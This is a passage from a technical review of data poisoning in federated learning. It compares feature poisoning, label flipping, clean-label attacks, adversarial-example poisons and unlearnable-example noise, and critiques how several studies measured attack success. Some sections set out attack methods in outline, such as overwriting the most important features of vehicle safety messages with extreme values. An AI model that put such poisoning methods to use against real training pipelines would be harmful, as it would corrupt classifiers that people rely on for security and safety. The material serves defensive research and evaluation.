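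The attacker now picks 10 percent of the class-0 samples at random and moves them to +3 without changing their labels. The estimated mean of class 0 becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6, and the threshold moves to (−0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.2. The classifier then misses 21.2 percent of class-1 cases.

That calculation assumes the attacker can edit every client's data. If only three of ten equal clients make these edits, the attacker moves 3 percent of all class-0 samples and the threshold shifts by 0.06. The three clients can compensate by moving all their class-0 samples, which puts the threshold at 0.6.

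| Class-0 samples moved to +3 | Threshold | Class-1 cases missed | Class-0 cases misclassified | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10% in three of ten clients | 0.06 | 17.4% | 14.5% | 15.9% |
| 10% in every client | 0.2 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 16.3% |
| all in three of ten clients | 0.6 | 34.5% | 5.5% | 20.0% |

The threshold shifts by half the share of class-0 samples moved, multiplied by the average distance they move (here 4). A tight feasible set severely limits the attack. If the attacker could change each input by at most 0.5, editing 10 percent of the class-0 samples in every client would move the threshold by only 0.025.

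The overall error hardly changes with small shifts, because class 0 gains almost exactly what class 1 loses. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, prove a similar result for a backdoor attack on two normally distributed classes. Poisoning a small fraction $\pi$ of the attacked class changes clean accuracy only in proportion to $\pi^2$. Their attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned samples, but the cancellation between classes is the same as in the table.

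In logistic regression, the moved samples would also flatten the slope. At the clean solution, a class-0 sample at −1 has an error of 0.12 and pulls the slope up slightly. At +3, its error is nearly 1 and its input is three times as far from zero, so it pulls the slope down about 25 times as hard. It also pulls the offset down about eight times as hard, which moves the boundary to the right. Koh and Liang point out that outliers with a high loss can dominate the parameters.

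If three clients move all their class-0 samples, their data has class 0 at +3 and class 1 at +1, which reverses the order of the classes. The midpoints can still be averaged, but a logistic regression trained on such a client's data would learn a negative slope, and the average of the clients' models would depend on how long each client trained.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* by Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) is the closest theoretical treatment of this example and finds a similar reversal. It derives the best possible attack on two one-dimensional normal classes when the attacker may add a limited number of samples between $-u$ and $u$, with either label. The best attack places every poisoned sample at an end of the range, with the label of the class that normally lies toward the other end. This shifts the boundary when $u$ is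 small, but when $u$ is large enough it makes the classifier assign each side to the wrong class. For classes at −1 and +1, that reversal would mean an error of 84.1 percent.

Damage also depends on how far apart the classes are compared with their spread. If the means were at −3 and +3, a threshold shift of 0.2 would raise the share of class-1 cases missed only from 0.13 to 0.26 percent, because so few samples lie near the boundary. Suya and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they attacked linear classifiers by adding poisoned samples equal to 3 percent of the training set. Error rose by 2.7 percentage points on the task of distinguishing 6s from 9s in MNIST, where the classes are 6.9 standard deviations apart along the direction the classifier uses. It rose by 31.9 points on the Enron emails, where the distance is 1.2 standard deviations. The set of poisoned samples the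 attacker could choose from was also much larger relative to that distance for Enron, so the comparison doesn't isolate either cause. Because the attacks added samples and could use false labels, the figures help show which tasks are vulnerable but don't measure the effect of feature poisoning.

The threshold example leaves out chance differences between clients. With 50 samples per class, an honest client's threshold would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A client that moved 10 percent of its class-0 samples would report a threshold of 0.2 on average, which some honest clients would also report by chance.

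### When the representation moves too

The earlier layers of a deep network turn the input into a list of numbers, the representation $\phi(x)$, and the last layer is essentially a logistic regression on those numbers. For two classes, the gradient for the last layer is $(p-y)\,\phi(x)$. Training also updates the earlier layers, so an altered input can move the boundary within the representation space or change where the network maps inputs in that space.

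In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues tried to make a network misclassify a particular test image, the target. They slightly altered an image from another class so that its representation nearly matched the target's, then added it to the training data with its correct label. When they retrained only the last layer of a network that distinguishes dogs from fish, the decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, placing both the altered image and the target on the side of the altered image's class. One altered image was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The setting was unusually favourable to the attacker because the layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training samples, so it could fit any single sample.

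When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the boundary in the last layer barely moved. In their illustration with a single altered image, changes in the earlier layers returned that image to its own class and left the target where it was. The attack worked only with many altered images that also contained a faint overlay of the target. With 50 of them, it made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60 percent of the time. The network could no longer separate the target from the altered images, so the target's representation moved with them into their class.

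The same drift can occur when training starts from scratch. In one successful attack in *MetaPoison* (2020), which used 50 poisoned images, the target's representation moves steadily from its own class toward the poisoned class over 200 passes through the data. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), triggered CIFAR-10 images have pixels similar to those of ordinary images in their class, but their representations gather near the mean of the attacker's chosen class. Those images also carried false labels, so the altered pixels alone may not have caused the shift.

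An attack can succeed with a weaker trigger when the poisoned samples change the features a model learns. In Seddik and Seddik's analysis, the trigger affects a linear model only by shifting the mean of the poisoned samples, much as it affects the midpoint classifier. An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn a feature sensitive to the trigger, the required strength grows only about threefold. The proof covers a network with a single neuron and assumes that the network has already learned the best such feature. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks on networks that learned their features also needed a weaker trigger than attacks on networks with fixed features. It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain if the attacker had to keep the original labels.

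Deep networks can also resist attacks that would ruin a simple model. The loss of a linear or logistic regression is convex, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, and the data largely determine where training ends. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) report in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that earlier data poisoning had made models useless only in convex settings and had slightly lowered the performance of neural networks. Their own attack reduces a network to random guessing, but it recomputes the poisoned samples at every training step and can choose their labels.

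None of these experiments on representations used federated training, in which honest clients update the same early layers on their own data every round. Those updates might undo some of the shift between the attacker's rounds, or leave it in place if the clients have no data similar to the target.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* tests directed edits in a federation, using a small neural network and replacement values above the 99th percentile for malicious messages. As more vehicles were attacked, the attack's success rate rose considerably while clean accuracy stayed nearly constant, possibly because the network added only the region of extreme values to the benign class. A single-threshold classifier can't do this. Stable accuracy is weak evidence for this explanation, though, since even the single threshold could move by 0.2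 while the overall error rose by less than half a percentage point.

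## Random noise and edits to chosen features

Random noise is the simplest form of feature poisoning, since the attacker needs to know nothing about the model or the other clients. In the closest comparison with label flipping, noise never lowered accuracy below that of clean training in any of the 24 settings tested. Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, trained an image classifier across ten clients and corrupted between two and eight of them. In each corrupt client, 20 to 60 percent of the samples received either Gaussian noise on the image or a random false label, with the same clients and samples used in both cases. Clean training on CIFAR-10 reached 69.7 percent accuracy. With eight corrupt clients and 60 percent of their samples altered, false labels cut this to 31.1 percent, while noise raised it slightly to 70.8. On SVHN, a set of photographed house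 numbers, false labels lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 59.5 percent, while noise left it at 93.6.

Scott and colleagues think the noise worked like augmentation, the common practice of distorting training images so that a model copes better with variation. The noise was moderate, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the clients drew it afresh each time they used an image, so the network couldn't memorise a particular pattern. An attacker who added noise once and stored the result would lose that variety. Even in the worst case, more than half of all images stayed clean. The comparison with false labels is equal only in the number of samples altered, because an attacker can also make noise stronger, which isn't possible with a label.

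Stronger noise does lower accuracy. In *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) added noise to the normalised training images of 30 percent of the clients. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, about as large as the natural variation of the pixels. Under FedAvg, accuracy fell from 84.5 to 77.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 68.3 to 53.3 percent on Fed-ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion images from six medical centres. On FEMNIST it fell only from 74.0 to 72.4 percent, less than the variation between repeated runs. FEMNIST's handwritten characters are coarse and high in contrast, so they probably stay recognisable under noise that hides the texture of a skin lesion.

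Kirilenko and colleagues didn't measure how much false labels would have reduced accuracy in the same experiment, but their aggregation rule can score each client's reliability from its update. On CIFAR-10, clients with 50 or 80 percent false labels ended up with scores near zero, while clients with noisy images scored 0.15 to 0.2 and clean clients about 0.3. Noise may therefore be harder to detect than label flipping, even where it does less harm.

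In an older comparison, Tahmasebian and colleagues made 30 percent of the clients malicious and divided the data evenly. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the malicious clients added noise drawn uniformly from −1.4 to +1.4 and clipped the result to the 0-to-1 range. The table gives test accuracy in percent under FedAvg, first with the same ten clients in every round and then with ten drawn at random from 100.

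| Dataset | Clients in each round | Clean | Noisy inputs | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | same ten | 70.3 | 67.5 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ten of 100 | 69.2 | 63.3 | 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | same ten | 91.2 | 89.3 | 79.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ten of 100 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 10.0 |
| MNIST | same ten | 99.3 | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| MNIST | ten of 100 | 99.3 | 80.1 | 10.3 |

Label flipping did more damage than noise in five of the six rows. The exception is MNIST with fixed clients, where noise caused a drop of 7.2 percentage points and label flipping a drop of 4.7. Clipping may be part of the reason. With clipping, noise can only brighten a black pixel, raising its average value from 0 to 0.32, and can only darken a white one, lowering its average from 1 to 0.68. This shifts the average image as well as blurring it. But noise caused a drop of only 1.9 points on Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures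 also have black backgrounds, so clipping can't be the whole explanation.

The collapse in accuracy to 10 percent suggests that the malicious clients gave all their samples the same label. If they had mislabelled only one class, the model should still have recognised most of the other nine. Because clients are selected at random, both attacks are stronger in some rounds than in others. When 30 of the 100 clients are malicious, at least five of the ten selected clients are malicious in about one round in seven.

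False labels usually do more harm than noisy features, plausibly because a clean image with a false label contradicts honest clients' samples that look like it, and the model can't fit both. A very noisy image with a true label doesn't resemble anything in the honest clients' data, so a flexible network can learn to handle it separately.

### Choosing the features

An attacker who knows more can edit only the features that the classifier relies on most. The attacker can find them with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across samples and measures how much accuracy falls, or with SHAP, which scores features by their contribution to individual predictions. A malicious client can compute either on its own data, using the shared model that the server sends.

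Both methods can mislead the attacker when features overlap. If one column counts the packets in a connection and another counts the bytes, shuffling either one may reduce accuracy only slightly because the model can still use the other. Both columns would then look unimportant, although together they might decide the prediction. The attacker also can't work out from a column's importance what values to write into it. Random values mostly make the model rely on the column less, while values shifted in a consistent direction can move the decision boundary, as explained in the previous section.

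### Edited safety messages between vehicles

Connected vehicles broadcast short safety messages that give their position, speed and acceleration, and a false message could cause a crash. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* describes an attack on a classifier that separates benign messages from falsified ones. Each message has up to 22 features, some of which measure how well it agrees with neighbouring vehicles' reports. Each vehicle trains a model on its own messages and, without a central server, averages it with the models of the vehicles it is connected to. These connections change as traffic moves. Poison can therefore reach a vehicle that never communicates with the attacker's.

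The attacker alters a tenth of the benign messages, replacing the values of the features with the highest SHAP scores with extreme values from the vehicle's own malicious messages. The attack became more successful as more vehicles were compromised, while accuracy on clean data hardly changed.

Two choices make this close to a best case for the attacker. The experiment used the number of edited features that gave the highest success rate. It also overwrote each feature separately, so the extreme values may come from different messages and combine into one that no real vehicle would send. In practice, fewer edits are probably feasible, since speed, acceleration and position have to agree with each other.

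The experiment has no matching run with false labels or random noise. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) finds that false labels on some vehicles cause errors several connections away. But its attacker poisons the vehicles that classify best on their own, which a real attacker may have no way to identify, so its results aren't comparable with the experiment's.

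The proposed defence against the feature attack looks for benign-labelled messages whose features don't fit their label. It combines five suspicion scores:

- how much closer the message is to the average malicious message than to the average benign one, measured in standard deviations;
- how many of its important features lie in the extreme upper range of malicious messages;
- the share of malicious labels among the 11 most similar messages;
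- the model's loss on the message when the label is "benign";
- the number of near-identical messages, because the attacker writes the same values into every message it edits.

Each vehicle computes a weighted sum of the scores once, before federated training begins. The first score has the largest weight. The vehicle relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious, up to a fixed limit, and may delete others that exceed a stricter threshold. The model then learns from the attacker's relabelled samples that these extreme values indicate a malicious message. In the experiments, the defence kept the attack's success rate low without reducing clean accuracy.

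The defence fits this attack very closely. An attacker who varied the replacement values could avoid creating near-identical messages, and less extreme values would lower several of the other scores, though they would probably also weaken the attack. The defence also runs on the vehicles, so an attacker who controls a vehicle's software could skip it. It therefore helps only when the tampering happens before the data reach an honest program.

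The researchers then treat attack and defence as a game in which each side makes one choice. The attacker gains the success rate minus the cost of attacking. The defender loses the success rate, plus the cost of defending if it defends. For example, suppose the attack succeeds 80 percent of the time without the defence and 20 percent with it. If attacking costs more than 0.8, the attacker does not attack and the defender has no reason to defend. If attacking costs less than 0.2, the attacker always attacks, and defending is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the 0.6 reduction in success. If attacking costs between 0.2 and 0.8 and defending costs less than 0.6, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. At an attack cost of 0.5 and a defence cost of 0.3, the attacker attacks half the time and the defender defends half the time.

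Compromising more vehicles raises the attack's success rate and widens the range of costs at which attacking is worthwhile. Part of this result comes from the set-up, in which the researchers hold the attack's cost fixed as the number of compromised vehicles grows.

### Network traffic and the claim of unnoticed success

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, concluding that the server fails to detect feature poisoning while accuracy stays high, whereas label flipping is detected because it lowers accuracy. Their classifier separates benign from malicious network traffic in two datasets, CIC and UNSW, each with just over a million records. They describe a setup with ten clients, one of them poisoned, and plain FedAvg.

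The attack targeted the most important column in each dataset, which was found by training a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) and measuring permutation importance. In up to 25 percent of its records, the poisoned client replaced that column's value with a random one meant to make one class look like the other, and left the labels unchanged. The attacker edits benign records in the written description but malicious ones in the pseudocode.

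Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024) released an earlier version of the paper under the same title, with feature poisoning results that the final tables leave out. The table below combines the results from both versions for CIC, where the clean model had an accuracy of 96.80 percent. All figures are percentages.

| Poisoned share of the client's data | Label flipping: accuracy | Label flipping: "success" | Feature poisoning: accuracy | Feature poisoning: "success" |
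|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.28 | 95.64 | 96.42 | 96.28 |
| 2 | 5.37 | 94.57 | 26.92 | 28.09 |
| 3 | 96.80 | 3.29 | 4.91 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 94.86 | 5.39 | 86.11 | 86.16 |
| 5 | 77.39 | 22.92 | below 35 | below 36 |
| 7 | 12.56 | 87.20 | below 35 | below 36 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 96.70 | below 35 | below 36 |
| 15 | 4.47 | 95.43 | below 35 | below 36 |
| 20 | 12.81 | 87.18 | 74.27 | 77.63 |
| 25 | 92.04 | 7.97 | 96.80 | 96.71 |

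"Success" means something different for each attack. For label flipping, Nowroozi and colleagues flipped every label in the test set and measured accuracy against the false labels. With two classes, this figure is 100 minus the ordinary accuracy, because every wrong prediction matches the false label. The two figures add to almost exactly 100 in every run.

The feature poisoning attack edited the test records instead, giving each class the other class's average value in the important column. The success rate is nearly identical to accuracy, whether accuracy is high or low. The most likely explanation is that it counts correct answers on the edited records, though the paper doesn't say what it counts. If so, a success rate of 96 percent means that the edit had almost no effect.

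Rates such as 77.63 and 86.16 don't fit another possible explanation for the match, which is that success means a wrong prediction and the model relies almost entirely on the edited column. Swapping the column's values would then reverse nearly all of the model's predictions. Because the edit gives every record in a class the same value in that column, such a model would predict the same label for nearly all of them. Its success rate could only be close to 0, 100 or the share of one of the classes.

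The 2024 version also counts an attack as successful only if accuracy and success rate both reach 40 percent. Under the apparent definition of success rate, feature poisoning passes whenever the model works reasonably well, even if the attack has done nothing. Label flipping can pass only if accuracy falls between about 40 and 60 percent, which didn't happen in any of the 20 runs on the two datasets. Feature poisoning therefore wins the comparison because of the definitions. The final tables list only the feature-poisoning runs that passed, leaving out six of the ten runs on CIC and one run on UNSW that had 9.52 percent accuracy.

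Neither attack gets steadily stronger as the share of poisoned data rises. Flipping 1 percent of one client's labels apparently ruins the model, while flipping 3 percent leaves its accuracy exactly the same as with clean data. With ten equal clients, 1 percent of one client's labels is 0.1 percent of all training labels. In Scott and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points when about 4 percent of all labels were false. Poisoning the features of 0.1 percent of the data should also have almost no effect. In the midpoint classifier from the previous section, moving 0.1 percent of one class onto the other class's mean would shift the threshold by only 0.001.

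Unstable training is a better explanation for the swings. The clients' average losses ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, with 0.64 for clean training on CIC, which is close to the 0.693 of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half. The learning rate was also random, drawn from a range whose upper end was nearly 100 times its lower end. An accuracy of 96.80 percent appears three times in the CIC results, and its complement, 3.20 percent, appears once. A model that gave every record the same answer would score exactly one of these two figures if 96.8 percent of the test records belonged to one class. This is also an inference, but it would explain how a poorly trained network could jump between the two figures without an attack. On UNSW, the clean model's accuracy of 80.27 percent was lower than that of several poisoned models, one of which reached 90.66 percent.

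It is also unclear how many clients produced these results. The 2024 version describes two clients and the 2025 version describes ten, but the server's accuracy and success rate are identical in every row the two versions share. New training runs with ten clients would almost certainly have changed some of the figures. If the results come from the two-client experiment, the poisoned client had half the weight rather than a tenth.

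The 2025 version adds a defence called random deep feature selection. The server trains on a random subset of 50 or 400 features, so an attacker can't predict which ones will matter. On CIC with 1 percent poisoning, the reported success rate fell from 96.28 percent to 34.23 percent with 50 features and 14.30 percent with 400. With 25 percent poisoning and 400 features, it was 1.17 percent, and accuracy was 98.17 percent. Nowroozi and colleagues interpret this as strong protection. But if the success rate is still the share of edited records the model classifies correctly, the defended model gets almost all of them wrong, and the defence has made it far more sensitive to the edited column. If the definition changed, the figures from before and after the defence was added can't be compared. Training on the server would also require data there, which federated learning is supposed to avoid.

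### Control runs

A few extra runs, starting with repeated clean training, would settle most of these questions. Kirilenko and colleagues ran each setting three times, so readers can tell that the small drop on FEMNIST may be due to chance. In the network-traffic experiments, repeated clean runs would have shown whether accuracy swings between 4 and 97 percent without an attacker.

An evaluation also has to run the clean model on the same test inputs as the poisoned one, because some of them may already produce the result the attacker wants. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports this baseline for a label-flipping attack that tries to make a model classify circles as donuts. It was 0.60 percent, or 3 of 500 test images. In one run, half the clients were malicious and had 50.1 percent of the total weight, but the attack's success rate was no higher than this baseline. In another, three of ten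 clients were malicious, but they held 64.3 percent of the circle images, and the success rate rose to 12.6 percent. For the vehicle attack, the equivalent baseline is the share of edited malicious messages that a clean model classifies as benign.

A random version of the attack shows whether the attacker's choices matter. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) compares an attack that chooses which labels to flip with one that flips labels at random. Random flips were consistently weaker, so the damage wasn't due to label noise alone. Feature poisoning needs two such controls. Writing random values into the chosen features would test whether the direction of the edit matters, and writing extreme values into randomly chosen features would test whether choosing features by SHAP or permutation importance helped.

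To compare feature poisoning with label flipping, a study must alter the same samples in the same clients, as Scott and colleagues did, and define success the same way for both attacks. For a targeted attack on traffic classification, success could be the share of unedited malicious records that the model classifies as benign. The study should also report every dose it tried, including those at which the attack failed.

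## Adversarial perturbations used as training data

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute a useful change to every feature at once. The result is usually an adversarial example, which researchers first studied as a way to cause errors in trained models. Random noise, by contrast, does not depend on the model, and importance scores identify which features matter but not what values to give them.

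### Computing an adversarial example

For a model with fixed parameters $\theta^*$, an adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ whose perturbation $\delta$ solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta^*)$$

The attacker tries to maximize the loss on the true label $y$ without changing any feature by more than $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice.

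This attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, rather than the parameters as in training. In logistic regression that gradient is $(p-y)\,\theta$, so the best perturbation moves every feature by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The small changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). If every weight had a size of 0.05, a perturbation with $\epsilon = 8/255$ would shift the log-odds by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or 4.8, enough to cut a probability of 0.95 to 0.13. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically shifting the log-odds by only 0.09.

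In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so the attacker takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves any pixel that has passed the limit back within it. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. In a class-targeted version, the attacker chooses a wrong class and lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true one.

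### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An adversarial example leaves the model alone. In poisoning, the test inputs are clean and the perturbations change the model, so the attacker has to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L\big(x, y;\, \theta(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

The inner level trains the victim's model on the altered inputs, and the outer level evaluates that model's loss on clean inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the same scheme for targeted attacks but with a different outer goal. Evaluating one choice of $\delta$ takes a complete training run, and improving it by gradient descent requires differentiating through every step of that run.

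In federated learning, the inner level also includes the server's aggregation rule and the other clients' data, which the attacker can't see. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (2020) describes an attack that injects samples with fixed labels and repeatedly adjusts their features in the direction that raises the loss of chosen clients. The attack computes that direction from the conditions that hold at the inner problem's optimum. Deep networks rarely reach such an optimum, so attacks on them need cruder approximations. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) replaces the two levels with a search for inputs whose gradient approximates a chosen one.

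### Training on adversarial examples

A much simpler approach is to ignore the inner level, compute ordinary adversarial examples against a fixed network and use them as training data. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did this with a network already trained on clean data. They perturbed every training image, kept its original label and trained new networks from scratch on the result. The table gives the accuracy of these networks, all ResNet-18s, on clean images, in percent. ImageNet is a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

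| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56 | 66.56 |
| Random noise, limit 8/255 | 90.52 | not tested |
| Adversarial, limit 4/255 | 40.14 | 45.07 |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 6.25 | 36.63 |
| Class-targeted, limit 4/255 | 23.79 | 3.57 |
| Class-targeted, limit 8/255 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

Both kinds of adversarial poison pushed accuracy on CIFAR-10 below the 10 percent expected from random guessing at the 8/255 limit, though not at 4/255. An earlier attack, which approximated the two-level problem by aligning gradients, left accuracy at 53.67 percent. The poison also reduced the accuracy of four other types of network to between 6 and 11 percent. The figures for untargeted perturbations somewhat overstate their typical effect, because it varied with the random starting point and Fowl and colleagues reported some of the better runs.

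The ResNet-18 classified 99.99 percent of the perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16 percent of the same images without the perturbation. Its mistakes were systematic. When the attacker had pushed dog images toward "cat" but left them labelled "dog", it classified clean cats as dogs.

Fowl and colleagues then relabelled each perturbed image with the class that the original network assigned to it after the perturbation, so an image of a dog perturbed toward "cat" was now labelled "cat". Every new label looks wrong to people, but accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25 to 78.98 percent. Changing both the images and the labels did far less damage than changing the images alone.

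Fowl and colleagues tested whether the new labels alone could explain the result by revealing the original network's decision boundary. They had the CIFAR-10 network label photographs of house numbers, then trained a new network on those. It reached 30.19 percent on CIFAR-10, which is well above chance, so the labels do pass on some information, but far below 78.98 percent. In another test, they removed all images of cats from the relabelled dataset. The new network could still recognise cats, which it must have learned from images of another class perturbed toward "cat".

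### Features of another class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had introduced this relabelling test and a theory to explain it. For two classes with labels $y$ of −1 and +1, they define a feature as any function $f(x)$ of the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted perturbation:

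$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

The shape of an ear is probably robust in this sense. A faint texture that is more common in cat photographs may be useful but not robust, because a small perturbation can add or erase it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps with prediction, even one people can't see. On this theory, an adversarial perturbation toward "cat" adds genuine but fragile cat features to a picture of a dog.

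To test the theory, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every training image toward another class, labelled it with that class and trained a new network. With randomly chosen classes, the network reached 63.3 percent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3 percent after clean training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9 and 96.6 percent. The network might still have learned from visible features, because a perturbation could slightly strengthen those of the new class. They therefore ran a version in which all images from one original class received the same new label. A network that relied on visible features would then have learned to associate them with the wrong class and failed on normal images, but the trained network classified 43.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly.

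The theory accounts for Fowl and colleagues' results quite well. When a dog image is perturbed to contain fragile cat features but keeps the label "dog", the network learns to associate those features with "dog", and clean cat images contain them too. The perturbed images are therefore mislabelled with respect to these features, although a human would judge every label correct.

Some adversarial examples don't fit the theory. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. They would presumably make poor poison. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes more broadly that fragile features are real features. It argues that if they were as useful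 as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. Even if that objection is right, a feature can poison a classifier without being useful for anything else.

### Noise that lowers the loss

Perturbations can also ruin training by making the loss smaller. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people post photographs online that companies couldn't use to train models. Their error-minimising noise solves

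$$\min_\theta \sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

The procedure trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower that network's loss on the correct labels, and repeats until the network makes almost no errors on the noisy images. Adding noise within the usual limit of 8/255 to every training image reduced a new ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.77 to 19.93 percent. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 60.42 to 12.20 percent.

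Huang and colleagues explain that a sample with almost no loss gives the network nothing to learn. This agrees with the gradient formula for logistic regression, in which a sample's contribution shrinks to zero as its error $p-y$ approaches zero. But a new network starts with random weights and a high loss on images with the added noise. The noise can lower that loss only after the network learns to respond to it, so the noise must contain a pattern that networks learn easily.

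Huang and colleagues also tested noise that raises the loss and found that it didn't stop a network from learning when each image had its own perturbation. Fowl and colleagues found the opposite. The instability they describe may explain part of the disagreement, because untargeted perturbations can push most images into a few classes. The perturbation is then only weakly related to the image's label, and the network can learn without relying on it.

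### Perturbations as shortcuts

Error-minimising noise pushes an image toward its own class, so its harm can't come from features of another class. A rival account is that all these perturbations act as shortcuts. The network learns to rely on a simple pattern that predicts the training labels, then fails on clean images because they lack the pattern. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) traces this account to the finding that the perturbations are linearly separable, meaning a linear classifier can identify an image's class from the perturbation alone.

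Huang and colleagues added the same random noise pattern to every image in a class, with a different pattern for each class, and the network eventually learned the patterns instead of the images. Adding independent noise to each image had no such effect. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because the network learned something about the images before it came to depend on the noise.

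Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, designed a shortcut without using a model or any images. They fill a blank grid with noise in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of its neighbours, with different weights for each class. No two images carry the same noise, but a small filter built from a class's weights outputs exactly zero on that class's noise. A three-layer network with parameters set by hand can therefore classify the noise perfectly. Adding noise generated from the same ten sets of weights to all training images reduced accuracy on clean images from 93.62 to 11.75 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.65 to 11.65 percent on STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs.

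Noise made without any pictures can't contain features of real cats, so a strong poison doesn't need such features. But the shortcut account alone doesn't explain why a network trained on relabelled adversarial examples can recognise clean images. The two accounts are compatible if the perturbations that Fowl and colleagues used are shortcuts made of another class's features. This would also explain the difference in test accuracy. Clean test images contain no autoregressive noise, so a network that relies on it classifies them almost at random, with about 10 percent accuracy. They do contain the features that a network trained on adversarial examples relies on, but that network has learned to associate those features with the wrong class, so its accuracy is worse than chance.

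### When only part of the data is poisoned

All these results come from perturbing the entire training set. That is realistic for a social media company that alters every photograph it publishes, but malicious clients usually hold a minority of the data. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 when the researchers left some images clean. Each cell gives the accuracy, in percent, after training on the mixture, followed by the accuracy after training on only the clean images.

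| Share poisoned | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial examples | Autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38 / 93.75 | 93.65 / 93.90 | – |
| 40% | 93.10 / 92.56 | – | – |
| 50% | – | 92.20 / 92.48 | – |
| 60% | 91.90 / 89.77 | – | 87.63 / 90.84 |
| 80% | 86.85 / 84.30 | 88.23 / 87.90 | 83.28 / 87.90 |
| 90% | – | 85.34 / 82.30 | 76.13 / 81.01 |
| 95% | – | – | 62.69 / 74.97 |
| 100% | 19.93 | 6.25 | 11.75 |

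Poisoning 20 percent of the images reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with fully clean training. When 80 percent of the images were adversarial examples, accuracy was still 88.23 percent. The network still learns to recognise real objects from the clean images, and it can learn the perturbations separately.

The second number in each cell is the more informative comparison for a federated attacker, because it corresponds to malicious clients that stay away. Error-minimising noise did less damage than withholding the same images at every share tested below 100 percent. Adversarial examples did about a quarter of a point more damage than withholding at 20 and 50 percent, and less at 80 and 90 percent. Only autoregressive noise was clearly worse than withholding. It did 3.2 points more damage at 60 percent, the smallest share tested for it.

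Recent methods haven't changed this much. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports only a slight fall in accuracy compared with clean training when 10 to 30 percent of the images are poisoned. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that, for most proportions of poisoned images, training on the mixture gives nearly the same accuracy as training on the clean images alone, and presents this as a success. It is a success for someone protecting photographs, because the protected images contribute nothing to the model, but an attacker who wants to damage the model does no more harm than a client that drops out.

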